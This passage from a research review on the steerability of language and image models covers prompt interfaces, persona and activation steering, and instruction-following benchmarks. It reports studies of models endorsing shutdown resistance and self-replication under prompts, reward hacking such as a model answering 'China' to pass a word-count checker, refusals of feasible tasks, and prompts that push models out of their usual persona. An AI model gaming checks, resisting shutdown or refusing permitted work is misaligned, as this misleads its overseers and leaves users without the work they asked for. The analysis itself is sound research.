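| Method | Gain, ordinary images | Closer at the end | Gain, tile patterns | Closer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
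| Choosing variations | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing variations, with trained step sizes | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

Only the trained version's improvement was more than twice the improvement from rewriting prompts. The exact ratio is uncertain because the gain from rewriting prompts on ordinary images has a standard error of 0.010. DreamSim was both the training signal and the final score, so human ratings would have been a useful check.

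The advantage might be smaller with better models. In the main study, people using eight newer models raised their average score from 0.639 to 0.695 by rewriting prompts, about as much as the best method achieved on ordinary images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The goals differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*The Steerability of Generative Models* (Bentley, 2025), a thesis based on the same experiments, treats such interfaces as things to design and optimise in their own right. Several user studies from 2026 take the same approach with goals closer to those of real users.

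In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026), 128 people chose what they wanted to make. In one condition they wrote their own prompts, and in the other the system showed them multiple-choice questions with a picture for each answer. Someone who typed "an app icon for hiking" might choose between a mountain, a backpack and a pair of boots as the main element. The system picks questions whose answers are uncertain and likely to affect the result, then writes the prompt. People who used it rated the match with their intentions 19.8% higher than people who wrote their own prompts, and they reported no more effort.

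The participants chose their own goals, which makes the task more realistic than copying a picture but means nobody else can check how close they came. Wen and colleagues also found that the questions helped people discover preferences they hadn't been able to express. Some of the higher ratings could therefore come from people settling on goals the model could easily meet, which is good for the user but isn't the same as reaching a fixed target.

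The best interface also depends on the change the user wants. Park, George and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations*, had 30 designers and design students edit images with text, with pen marks, and with both. Pen marks were faster and clearer for moving or resizing things, while text worked well for materials and overall style. Participants rated the combination highest. A text-only study would have underestimated how steerable the same system can be for layout.

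Putting a picture into words is still difficult with newer models. In *OnomaCompass* (2026), a study of texture design, participants found Google's Nano Banana image model controllable when they could state clearly what they wanted. Their main complaint was the effort this took, and some felt that prompts could only produce what they had already imagined. These are interview comments rather than measurements, but they concern a more recent model than any that Vafa and colleagues tested.

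*DimSteer* (2026) gave 16 people sliders for adjusting the style of a text without having to describe the change they wanted. They generally found the labels descriptive and the effects predictable, but were less confident that a slider changed only the attribute on its label. Thirteen used a view that marked every difference between the old and new drafts, and nine kept it open throughout the slider tasks.

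## Experiments that steer style, persona and behavioural tendencies

Experiments that generate their requests automatically take the user's skill out of the result, and they can measure exactly what changed in each output.

### Rewriting texts

Chang and colleagues paired each of 64 source texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and TV recaps with 32 targets, for a total of 2,048 requests. Each request called for changes to three of four attributes (reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary diversity and length) and no change to the fourth. A typical prompt asked for a rewrite that was longer, more formal and less diverse in its language, with nothing else changed, even if the result sounded awkward.

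The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. If Llama's error were entirely in reading difficulty, the rewrite would be about four and a half school grades from its target.

Larger models were better at judging how much to change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Some miscalibration is unavoidable because words like "slightly" and "much" are vague. Side effects hardly decreased with model size. The lowest median orthogonality for any model was 0.718 (Llama 3.3 70B), which means the actual change pointed about 46 degrees away from the requested one. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models showed the same pattern.

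Many of the side effects come from attributes that move together. When a prompt asked for a text that was harder to read and didn't mention formality, Llama 3.3 70B usually made the text more formal too. Its median steering error was 0.404 on requests to move both attributes in the same direction, such as harder to read and more formal, and 0.535 on requests to move them in opposite directions, such as harder to read but less formal.

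Formality depends on the mix of parts of speech, not the length of words or sentences, so the formulas don't force the two attributes to change together. The link also doesn't simply carry over from the source texts. Chang and colleagues analysed many rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B and removed the changes that the source and the request could explain. Many of the remaining correlations between attributes had the opposite sign to those in the source texts. This was a small analysis of one model, but it suggests that models add associations of their own.

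### Better prompts, more attempts and more training

Chang and colleagues tried to reduce the errors of Llama 3.1 8B by changing its prompt. They asked it to plan its edits first, listed specific edits such as using fewer contractions, and removed the instruction not to change anything else. The last two changes together cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, about the level of the 70B model with the standard prompt, but no prompt came close to eliminating side effects.

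Extra attempts helped more. The best of four rewrites by the 8B model had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 for a single rewrite. This shows that the small model can often produce a closer rewrite than its first, but not that it is better than GPT-4.1, which would also gain from extra attempts. These closer rewrites are rare among the small model's attempts, and each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

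Reinforcement learning can make rare good answers more common. Chang and colleagues tested this in a simpler setting, with only reading difficulty and formality and with one of them to change in each training request. The 8B model wrote 64 rewrites per request, and the training made the ones with low steering error more likely. They then tested it on source texts that it hadn't seen. The table gives averages, and the last two rows show what happened when the reward covered only one component of the error:

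| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

After training, a single rewrite was closer to the target on average than the best of 128 rewrites before training. The untrained model had few side effects mainly because it changed the texts so little. Its miscalibration was 0.986, almost what it would have scored by returning every text unchanged. The trained model made most of the requested change, and its side effects were larger but in about the same proportion to how much it changed the texts.

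The trained model was also tested on requests to change both attributes, which it hadn't been trained on. Before training, average orthogonality was 0.216 when the two attributes were to move in the same direction and 0.330 when they were to move in opposite directions. After training, the figures were 0.322 and 0.317. Chang and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes more independently. But the gap shrank almost entirely because side effects got worse on the easier, same-direction requests, so this is weak evidence of finer control.

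### Exact feedback over several turns

People usually respond to a bad rewrite by asking for another. Cheng and colleagues simulated this with a user who gave unusually informative feedback. They asked small open models for a story with a target formality between 0 and 1, and a classifier scored the result. In the next prompt, they gave the model the target and the score and told it whether the story was too formal or too informal.

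The models often overshot instead of settling on the target. When the first prompt included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole range of formality by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Examples helped the first two models more than feedback did, while feedback helped SmolLM3-3B more than examples did.

Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The range of formality that prompts could reach grew with model size throughout, but calibration improved little beyond 4 billion parameters. Even the 14B model missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random outputs. This is partly because, without example scores, a model has no information about what text a classifier will score as 0.35.

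The results also depended heavily on the attribute. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated on text length but poorly calibrated on formality. A model's steerability on one attribute is a poor guide to its steerability on another.

### Personas

Miehling and colleagues measured how far prompts could move six open models along 32 persona dimensions, covering personality, politics, ethics and attitudes to risk. For the agreeableness dimension, they asked Llama 3 8B whether it often started arguments, and it replied that it was a digital assistant and didn't argue. After they added the principle "I often ignore other people's needs and happiness", it answered that it loved to stir the pot.

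The table shows the average effect of a single principle on the personality dimensions. The first two columns of figures are the steerability indices, written as positive when the model moved in the intended direction. The last column is their sum.

| Model | Towards the trait | Away from the trait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
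| Granite 7B | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Granite 13B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Phi-3 medium | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

All six models moved further away from a trait than towards it, possibly in part because their baselines left less room to move upwards. Adding the two indices largely avoids this problem because the baseline roughly cancels out. The total is then roughly the distance between a model's behaviour under opposite principles, as a share of the full range.

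Within the Granite and Phi-3 families, the larger model has the higher total, which fits Miehling and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more steerable. Size is a poor guide between families, since Llama 3 8B moved across 86% of the range and the larger Granite 13B across only 33%. Size isn't the same as capability, so the Llama models may still have been more capable overall, but differences in training are another likely cause of the gap.

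Adding principles usually strengthened the effect, and the more advanced models needed fewer of them. But sometimes extra principles weakened it, most noticeably with Phi-3 medium. Miehling and colleagues suggest that a long list of principles may resemble a known attack that fills a prompt with examples of bad behaviour, so a model defended against that attack might also resist the list.

Some newer models also have trouble with personas far from their usual behaviour. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested models including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on 800 fictional characters, with 200 at each of four moral levels. Each prompt described the character and scene and told the model it was an expert actor. AI judges deducted points for anything out of character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for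 egoists and 2.62 for villains. Models often replaced scheming with open aggression, as when Claude Opus 4.1 turned a battle of wits between two manipulators into a shouting match.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. Their breakdown by trait only partly supports this. Negative traits received larger average penalties than positive ones (3.41 against 3.16), but "loyal" moral paragons lost more points than "cruel" villains (3.43 against 3.33).

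The study by Yi and colleagues gives little sign that steerability follows general ability. It lists villain scores for 18 model versions alongside their scores on Arena, a site where people vote between answers from anonymous chatbots. The rank correlation between the two is about −0.01. GLM-4.6 ranked first at playing villains and tenth on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 in its reasoning mode tied for first on Arena and ranked 14th at playing villains.

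Arena scores and the ability to play a villain may still be related in general. All 18 versions were strong chatbots with similar Arena scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and several were variants of the same model. Developers may also have made models worse at playing villains while pursuing other goals. But among these models of roughly similar quality, users' general preferences didn't predict which would follow this kind of specification best.

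### Steering through internal activations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can steer it without a prompt. In the most common method, they record the model's activations on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that don't, subtract the second average from the first, and add the resulting "steering vector" to the model's activations as it writes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied why this works for some behaviours and not others, using 36 datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat. The vectors often worked on average, but their effect varied between inputs and was sometimes the opposite of the one intended. They were more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that the method fails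 when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. Vectors can also have side effects. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that sycophancy and warmth tended to change together unless the method separated them.

Prompts usually work better than steering vectors for precise requests. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at three levels of detail, for example enthusiasm, then celebratory emphasis, then the word "hooray". With Gemma 2 9B, prompts scored around 3 at every level on a scale from 0 to 4 that combined the target behaviour with fluency and relevance. A simple steering vector scored 2.76 on broad targets and 0.07 on the narrowest, while the best of the trained vectors fell from 2.94 to 1.72.

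The effect of activation steering also depends on a model's defaults. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to amplify 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Traits that the models already showed strongly, including all nine related to working as an agent, barely changed. The largest gains were in hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. Zeng and colleagues only tried to strengthen traits, so their study doesn't show how easily a vector could weaken the defaults. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) tested both directions for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. Vectors moved models further towards refusing correction than towards accepting it, because the models were already highly corrigible.

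### Resisting shutdown and other instrumental strategies

One argument that more capable systems will be harder to steer rests on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that systems with very different goals will adopt similar strategies that help with almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* tested whether a short addition to the prompt could encourage or suppress such strategies in Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters.

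The study used three versions of each model. The Base version had no training to follow instructions, the Instruct version did, and the Thinking version was tuned for longer reasoning. Each model responded to 76 written scenarios with two different endings. One ending told it to put finishing its objective first and to keep control of the resources it needed. The other demanded transparency and compliance with human overrides, and forbade deception, resisting shutdown and self-replication. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed an instrumental strategy:

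| Model | Encouraging ending | Suppressing ending | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 66% | 24% | 42 |
| 4B Instruct | 72% | 4% | 68 |
| 4B Thinking | 82% | 10% | 72 |
| 30B Base | 60% | 25% | 35 |
| 30B Instruct | 82% | 3% | 79 |
| 30B Thinking | 73% | 4% | 69 |

With the suppressing ending, the larger Instruct and Thinking models gave fewer such answers than the smaller ones. The study presents this as evidence that greater capability need not weaken control, but the differences are small. The published percentages match counts out of 71 answers, so the smaller Instruct model gave three such answers and the larger gave two, while the smaller Thinking model gave seven and the larger gave three. The paper cautions against reading much into a few percentage points.

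The study's measure of steerability, the gap between the two endings, has no consistent relationship with model size. From 4B to 30B, it grew for the Instruct models and shrank for the other two types. As with InstructGPT, training a model to follow instructions increased steerability more than making it larger did. Among the 30B models, the gap was 35 points for Base and 79 for Instruct.

Refusals account for some of the suppression. With the suppressing ending, the 30B Instruct and Thinking models refused about 20% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for their 4B counterparts. A model that refuses avoids the unwanted strategy but leaves the task undone. The study included no runs without either ending, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from encouragement and how much from suppression.

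The scenarios also test what a model writes rather than what it does. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, describes it as measuring whether a model expresses the reasoning associated with such behaviour. A model that endorses copying itself in a one-off answer might not try to do so as an agent, and a model that rejects the idea in an answer might still try it.

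The study's most useful contribution may be its distinction between authorised and unauthorised steerability. Authorised steerability is how reliably a system's builders and users can get the behaviour they intend, and unauthorised steerability is how easily an attacker can get behaviour the builders prohibit. A gap of 79 points means that a builder can suppress instrumental strategies with a few sentences and an attacker can bring them out with a few different ones, but a single steerability score would count both as strengths.

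The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A company that offers its model only through its servers can watch for misuse and keep attackers from altering the model directly, though attackers can still try to steer it with prompts.

### Formulas, short conversations and older models

Chang and colleagues used fixed formulas to avoid mistaking measurement errors for steering errors, but a formula may not match what a reader notices. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two texts was more formal or harder to read, its choices agreed with the formulas about 73% of the time, compared with 84% for length and 67% for diversity of vocabulary. Some of the disagreement may come from errors by the judge, which was a small model.

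In one example, the model trained with reinforcement learning was asked to make a news story less formal. It changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted" and added interjections and filler. The formality score fell as requested, but the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33, which raised the measured reading difficulty from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6. That is a substantial side effect according to the formula, although many readers might not find the chattier version harder to read.

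The formulas also don't measure meaning. Chang and colleagues filtered out rewrites unrelated to their sources, but a rewrite could pass that check and still lose important details. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models often missed a requested reading level, and notes that rewriting for readability often changes the meaning.

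Apart from those by Cheng and colleagues, the prompt experiments here mostly test a single response. A user who can point out a side effect might correct it on the second turn or cause a new one. Cheng and colleagues tested repeated feedback only on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the overshooting may not occur in much larger ones.

The rewriting results are also dated. The newest OpenAI model in the main comparison was GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Chang and colleagues moved the results for two reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, to an appendix because so many of their answers were refusals or cut off early. There appears to be no published rerun on the leading models of 2026, even though the test is open source and scores rewrites by formula, without human raters.

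## Instruction-following benchmarks

Developers often report how well their models follow instructions, usually as a score on a benchmark of explicit constraints. Each task combines a request, such as writing a short essay about renewable energy, with one or more constraints that an answer either meets or doesn't. The per-constraint pass rate is the share of constraints that a model meets across all tasks, and the all-constraints pass rate is the share of tasks on which it meets every constraint. If each task has ten constraints and a model always meets exactly nine of them, it scores 90% on the first measure and zero on the second.

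A short program can check constraints on form, such as a word count or a required keyword, and it gives the same result every time. It can't check whether an essay suits ten-year-olds or keeps a friendly tone, so researchers use another language model to judge such requirements, usually with a checklist of yes-or-no questions.

### IFEval and its replacements

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that uses only programs to check whether a model followed instructions. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. It avoids human graders, who are slow and expensive, and model judges, which may be biased or make mistakes.

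IFEval is now close to its ceiling. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that by 2025 many models scored above 80%, some with only 2 billion parameters. They argue that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraints without learning to follow constraints in general. To test this, they wrote 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and added them to 300 real chat requests.

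On this benchmark, IFBench, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The small open model Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Overfitting may not explain the whole gap, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench. More direct evidence of overfitting comes from an experiment in which they trained a model on IFEval's constraint types but with different numbers, for example a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. It did consistently worse than a model trained on the same range as the test, so what it learned about a constraint was partly tied to particular numbers.

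*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests models on requirements that a program can't easily check. Experts wrote 1,645 prompts, each with a checklist of up to 20 criteria, and the model o3-mini graded each answer against its checklist. An answer passed only if it met every criterion. GPT-5 scored 77.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 74.7%. The experts kept only prompts on which a model had failed, so these scores don't estimate how often models succeed on everyday requests.

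### Adding constraints one at a time

Most IFEval and IFBench prompts have only one or two constraints. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on tasks with 1 to 12 constraints. The benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), uses 36 types of constraint, and programs check all of them. One task might require exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e", no word longer than eight characters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Before testing, a program rejects combinations of constraints that it can show to be impossible.

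Averaged over the models, the per-constraint pass rate falls slowly as the number of constraints, k, rises:

per-constraint pass rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Each added constraint therefore lowers the rate to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to tasks with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 points.

The all-constraints rate falls much faster, by roughly 31% with each added constraint. At eight constraints, the models satisfied about 41% of individual constraints but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of tasks. The all-constraints rate of the strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer.

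| Model | Per-constraint rate, 1 constraint | Per-constraint rate, 8 constraints | All-constraints rate, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4% | 23.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 12.4% |

The averages combine very different constraints. Across all tasks, models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time but rarely hit an exact word or character count. Many failures were near misses, such as 48 words when the task required exactly 50. Someone who asked for 50 words might accept 48, but a program that puts the text into a fixed-width field would not work with the wrong character count.

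It's also debatable whether such a miss is a failure of steering. Language models process text in chunks that are often longer than a single character, which makes exact character counts hard for them. If a model can't count characters reliably, its failure reflects a limit on its capability.

### Whether the failures are independent

Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between failures on two constraints. But if failures were fully independent, a model that satisfied each constraint with probability 0.41 would satisfy eight at once only 0.08% of the time (0.41⁸). The observed rate is 5.7%, about 70 times higher.

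Part of the difference comes from averaging strong and weak models. Suppose one model satisfies 80% of constraints and another 2%, for an average of 41%. The first would pass about 17% of eight-constraint tasks and the second almost none, for an average of 8.4%. The strong model accounts for most of the tasks passed, which can't be seen from the average per-constraint rate.

For the 15 real models, the same calculation raises each model's per-constraint rate at eight constraints to the eighth power and averages the results. This predicts a rate of 1.5%, three-quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5. Pooling therefore explains a large part of the discrepancy, but the observed rate is still nearly four times this prediction.

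Failures seem to cluster within particular answers. When a model refuses a task, it fails nearly all the constraints. When it writes the wrong number of sentences, it can fail several constraints that depend on the sentence count. Suppose a model gives no usable answer half the time and satisfies 80% of constraints otherwise. Its per-constraint rate is 40%. If failures were independent, it would pass 0.07% of eight-constraint tasks, but clustering raises this to 8.4%.

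Even a weak correlation between constraints can substantially raise the chance of meeting all eight. In a beta-binomial model where every pair of constraints has a correlation of 0.067, a success rate of 41% per constraint gives a joint rate of about 0.5%, six times the rate under independence. Vasileva's own comparison also shows more joint successes than expected under independence for every number of constraints from 1 to 11.

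Xu and colleagues tested independence separately for each model in ComplexIF, which removes the effect of pooling. All 14 models did better than independence predicted, by an average of 3 points on tasks with two constraints and 6 points on tasks with three. Xu and colleagues suggest that in some tasks, every constraint is hard to satisfy.

Vasileva concludes that the only effective remedy is for developers to make models more reliable on each constraint. That would help, but if many failures come from refusals or unfinished answers, fixing those would let models satisfy several more constraints at once.

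The two studies also differ on whether adding constraints makes each one harder to satisfy. In CSE, the per-constraint rate falls from the start. In ComplexIF, it stays between 33% and 40% for tasks with one to three constraints, although the all-constraints rate falls from 33.4% to 12.5%. Xu and colleagues' filter for solvable tasks may hide some of the difficulty, because the tasks with several constraints that pass it tend to have easier ones.

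### Newer models and more attempts

OpenAI's models improved quickly on CSE. GPT-5.2 satisfied every constraint on 18.8% of tasks, GPT-5.4 Pro on 23.2% and GPT-5.5 on 64.2%. This is strong evidence that models' ability to follow many constraints at once can improve within a few versions.

Some of the gain came from fewer refusals. GPT-5.2 refused about half the tasks it failed, even though they were possible, which amounts to about 41% of all tasks. GPT-5.5 refused 17% of the tasks it failed, or about 6% of all tasks. Among attempted tasks, the success rate still rose from about 32% to about 68%. The refused tasks may have been harder than the attempted ones, so these figures only roughly separate willingness from skill.

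The scores also depend on how much a model is allowed to write. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens (the chunks of text that models process), including their reasoning. Vasileva gave Claude 4.7 Opus a limit of 16,384, and its rank rose from tenth to second. Claude's results also exclude 340 tasks that Anthropic's safety filter blocked, while other models' refusals count as failures. These differences in test conditions may explain part of the gap between Claude and the models below it.

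Vasileva gave three models five tries at each task and counted a success if any try satisfied every constraint. This raised the success rate by at most 22 to 24 points, whereas independent tries would have raised it by more than 50. The models wrote different answers but often failed the same tasks again. Asking them to plan before writing had no consistent effect. Asking them to check and correct their answers added nothing for Claude 4.7 Opus, 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

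### Constraints on sections and whole documents

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) compares constraints on part of an answer with constraints on all of it, using LIFT-Bench, a set of 784 document-writing tasks. In the sectioned tasks, the model receives an outline with constraints for individual sections. For a document about the ice hockey world championships, the history section might have to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The whole-document tasks have no outline, and every constraint applies to the entire text.

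LIFT-Bench uses programs to check the outline, language, capitalisation, emoji and keyword counts. A model judge, Gemma 4 31B, checks whether the text covers the required content and includes any required tables, lists or code. The score is a weighted average over the constraints, so a model gets credit for the constraints it satisfies even if it misses others. It is therefore much easier to score 0.71 than to satisfy every constraint in 71% of responses.

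| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Most of the leading models scored around 0.9 on the sectioned tasks, which can have dozens of constraints. They did much worse on the whole-document tasks, which have at most ten. GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, trailed GPT-5.5 by 37 points on the sectioned tasks but matched it on the whole-document tasks, where it also scored above Claude Fable 5. The margins of error are 0.03 to 0.04, so its lead over Claude Fable 5 is less certain than the closing of its gap with GPT-5.5. Not all small models do well on these tasks, since GPT-5.4 nano scored only 0.58.

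The number of constraints doesn't explain why whole-document tasks are harder. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, every model except Qwen3.8 still scored significantly lower on the whole-document ones. This includes GPT-5 nano, which averages higher on whole-document tasks overall because it does so badly on sectioned tasks with many constraints.

The scoring formula explains little of the gap either. On sectioned tasks, following the outline counts for 10% of the score. With full marks for an outline on the whole-document tasks, GPT-5.5's score would have risen from 0.71 to about 0.74, still far below 0.96.

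Contradictory constraints are another possible cause, because the task-generation process doesn't check all of a task's constraints against one another. They can't explain all of GPT-5.5's shortfall, though, since Kimi K3 reached 0.84 on the same tasks.

Document length may also matter. A rule such as using a word no more than six times applies to the whole document, so a longer document gives a model more chances to break it. Models that write less might therefore follow such rules better, but this is a guess, and the cause is still unknown. A model's ability to follow many local instructions is, for now, a poor guide to how well it will follow a few global ones.

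The judge also makes mistakes. In a sample of 305 answers that people had also checked, it accepted 45 of the 78 that people rejected. When it saw the entire response and the full request instead of just the relevant passage, it accepted 68 of the 78. This leniency probably inflates the content scores, and it means the low whole-document scores are unlikely to be the result of harsh judging.

### Passing the check without doing the task

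Developers can turn a constraint checker into a training signal by rewarding a model each time its answer passes. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with an intermediate version of Tülu 3 8B that scored slightly lower than the finished model. Training raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The trained models tended to prioritize the constraint over the rest of the request. For example, a model asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word can satisfy the rule but write a poor recipe.

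Goldstein and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of program-checked constraints. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. One task was to write a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution without using any word more than four times. The model answered "China" and received full marks, because the program only counted repeated words.

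Reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measured reward without doing the intended task, makes a benchmark misleading as a measure of steerability. During the first 180 training steps, one model's IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 43.0%, while its score on AdvancedIF, where a judge checks a broader set of requirements, fell from 39.2% to 37.4%.

Rewarding content as well as form seems to help. Goldstein and colleagues trained the same model on tasks like those in LIFT-Bench, with a reward that also depended on whether the document covered the required material. The model's median answer stayed between 389 and 533.5 words. Its AdvancedIF score rose by only 0.9 points, to 40.1%, so the new reward prevented the damage more clearly than it improved instruction following in general. The training prompts also differed in other ways, but a version with whole-document constraints, closer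 to the original training data, didn't cause the collapse either.

*VerIF* (2025) likewise combined program checks with a model judge during training. Removing the judge lowered the trained model's IFEval score from 84.5% to 74.7%, even though IFEval is scored only by programs. It also lowered the score on CFBench, which covers a broader range of constraints, from 72% to 59%. Removing the program checks instead lowered the IFEval score to 76.2% but hardly changed the CFBench score.

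Models can find such shortcuts without training on the test. In CSE, 82% of the answers that passed the code-block constraint contained empty blocks. Another constraint required the first sentence to have as many words as the last, the second as many as the second-last, and so on. In 83% of its passing answers, Llama 3.1 405B repeated its opening sentences in reverse order. On one such task, Claude 4.7 Opus wrote new sentences, counted and revised them, and failed because two pairs differed in length by one word. A user would probably prefer Claude's answer to Llama's, even though only Llama's met the constraint as written.

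Checkers also reject good answers. Vasileva found that the checker for one ordering puzzle couldn't read some valid list formats, so about 27% of the sampled failures on that constraint were false. Errors like this affect some models more than others, because models format their answers differently.

### Size, reasoning and the choice of judge

In ComplexIF, users state constraints at different points in a conversation, and the model's last answer has to satisfy all of them. On the tasks where a program checks the constraints, the best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every constraint 48.4% of the time, and the average was 25.1%. Each task has only one to three constraints, but they come from IFBench and many are hard. One requires a 26-sentence story whose sentences start with the letters A to Z in order. The 12 models outside Google's Gemini family failed all 369 attempts, while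 Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31.

Larger models did modestly better, with Qwen3.5 improving from 14.8% at 4 billion parameters to 22.2% at 27 billion. Reasoning before answering made a larger difference. In a separate experiment with different sampling settings, it raised the 27B model's score from 22.3% to 37.6%, but increased the average response from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B improved from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort.

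These gains don't necessarily conflict with Vasileva's finding that planning doesn't help. Vasileva added a planning prompt to strong models, at least some of which already reasoned before answering, while Xu and colleagues compared the same model with reasoning on and off. Time to draft and check an answer could help even if an extra instruction to plan does not.

This improvement can count as steerability or capability, depending on what one holds fixed. The same trained model followed more of its instructions when it had more time to reason, so its score without reasoning understated what it could do. The lower score is still the relevant one for a user who can't wait or pay for the longer response.

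The models did much better on instructions that need a judge, such as keeping a persona. They satisfied 90.6% of individual requirements on the judged tasks, compared with 37.5% on the program-checked tasks. Judged tasks averaged nearly seven requirements each, so occasional misses added up, and the weakest model satisfied every requirement only 53% of the time. A low score on exact formatting therefore doesn't mean that a model ignores most of what people ask for.

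The judged scores depend on the judge. Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B grade the same answers, and each model's highest and lowest scores differed by 5 to 9 points. Claude was usually the most lenient judge and GPT-5.5 the strictest. All three agreed on about 90% of the judged requirements, but much of that agreement could have occurred by chance because most requirements were easy to pass. The judges ranked the models almost identically, so a single judge's rankings are more trustworthy than its absolute scores.

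Xu and colleagues varied the number of turns and constraints separately. They found no detectable effect of conversation length between four and ten user turns, and models followed early constraints as often as recent ones. In AdvancedIF, by contrast, GPT-5 scored 86.9% on single requests and 73.9% when instructions carried over from earlier in the conversation. The two parts contain different prompts, so the drop may come from harder instructions. The study by Xu and colleagues is therefore the better test of length, at least for conversations of up to ten turns.

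### How well the rankings agree

If these benchmarks measured the same general ability to follow instructions, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Within ComplexIF, the rankings on program-checked and judged tasks have a correlation of 0.92, although a different model comes first in each. For seven open models, the rank correlation between ComplexIF and IFBench is 0.82. The two benchmarks use the same types of constraint, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general ability than it seems.

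Comparing the three 2026 benchmarks is difficult because their authors tested mostly different models. Only seven models appear in more than one, and none appears in all three:

| Model | CSE, all constraints | ComplexIF, program-checked, all constraints | LIFT-Bench, sections | LIFT-Bench, whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.2% | – | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 48.4% | – | – |
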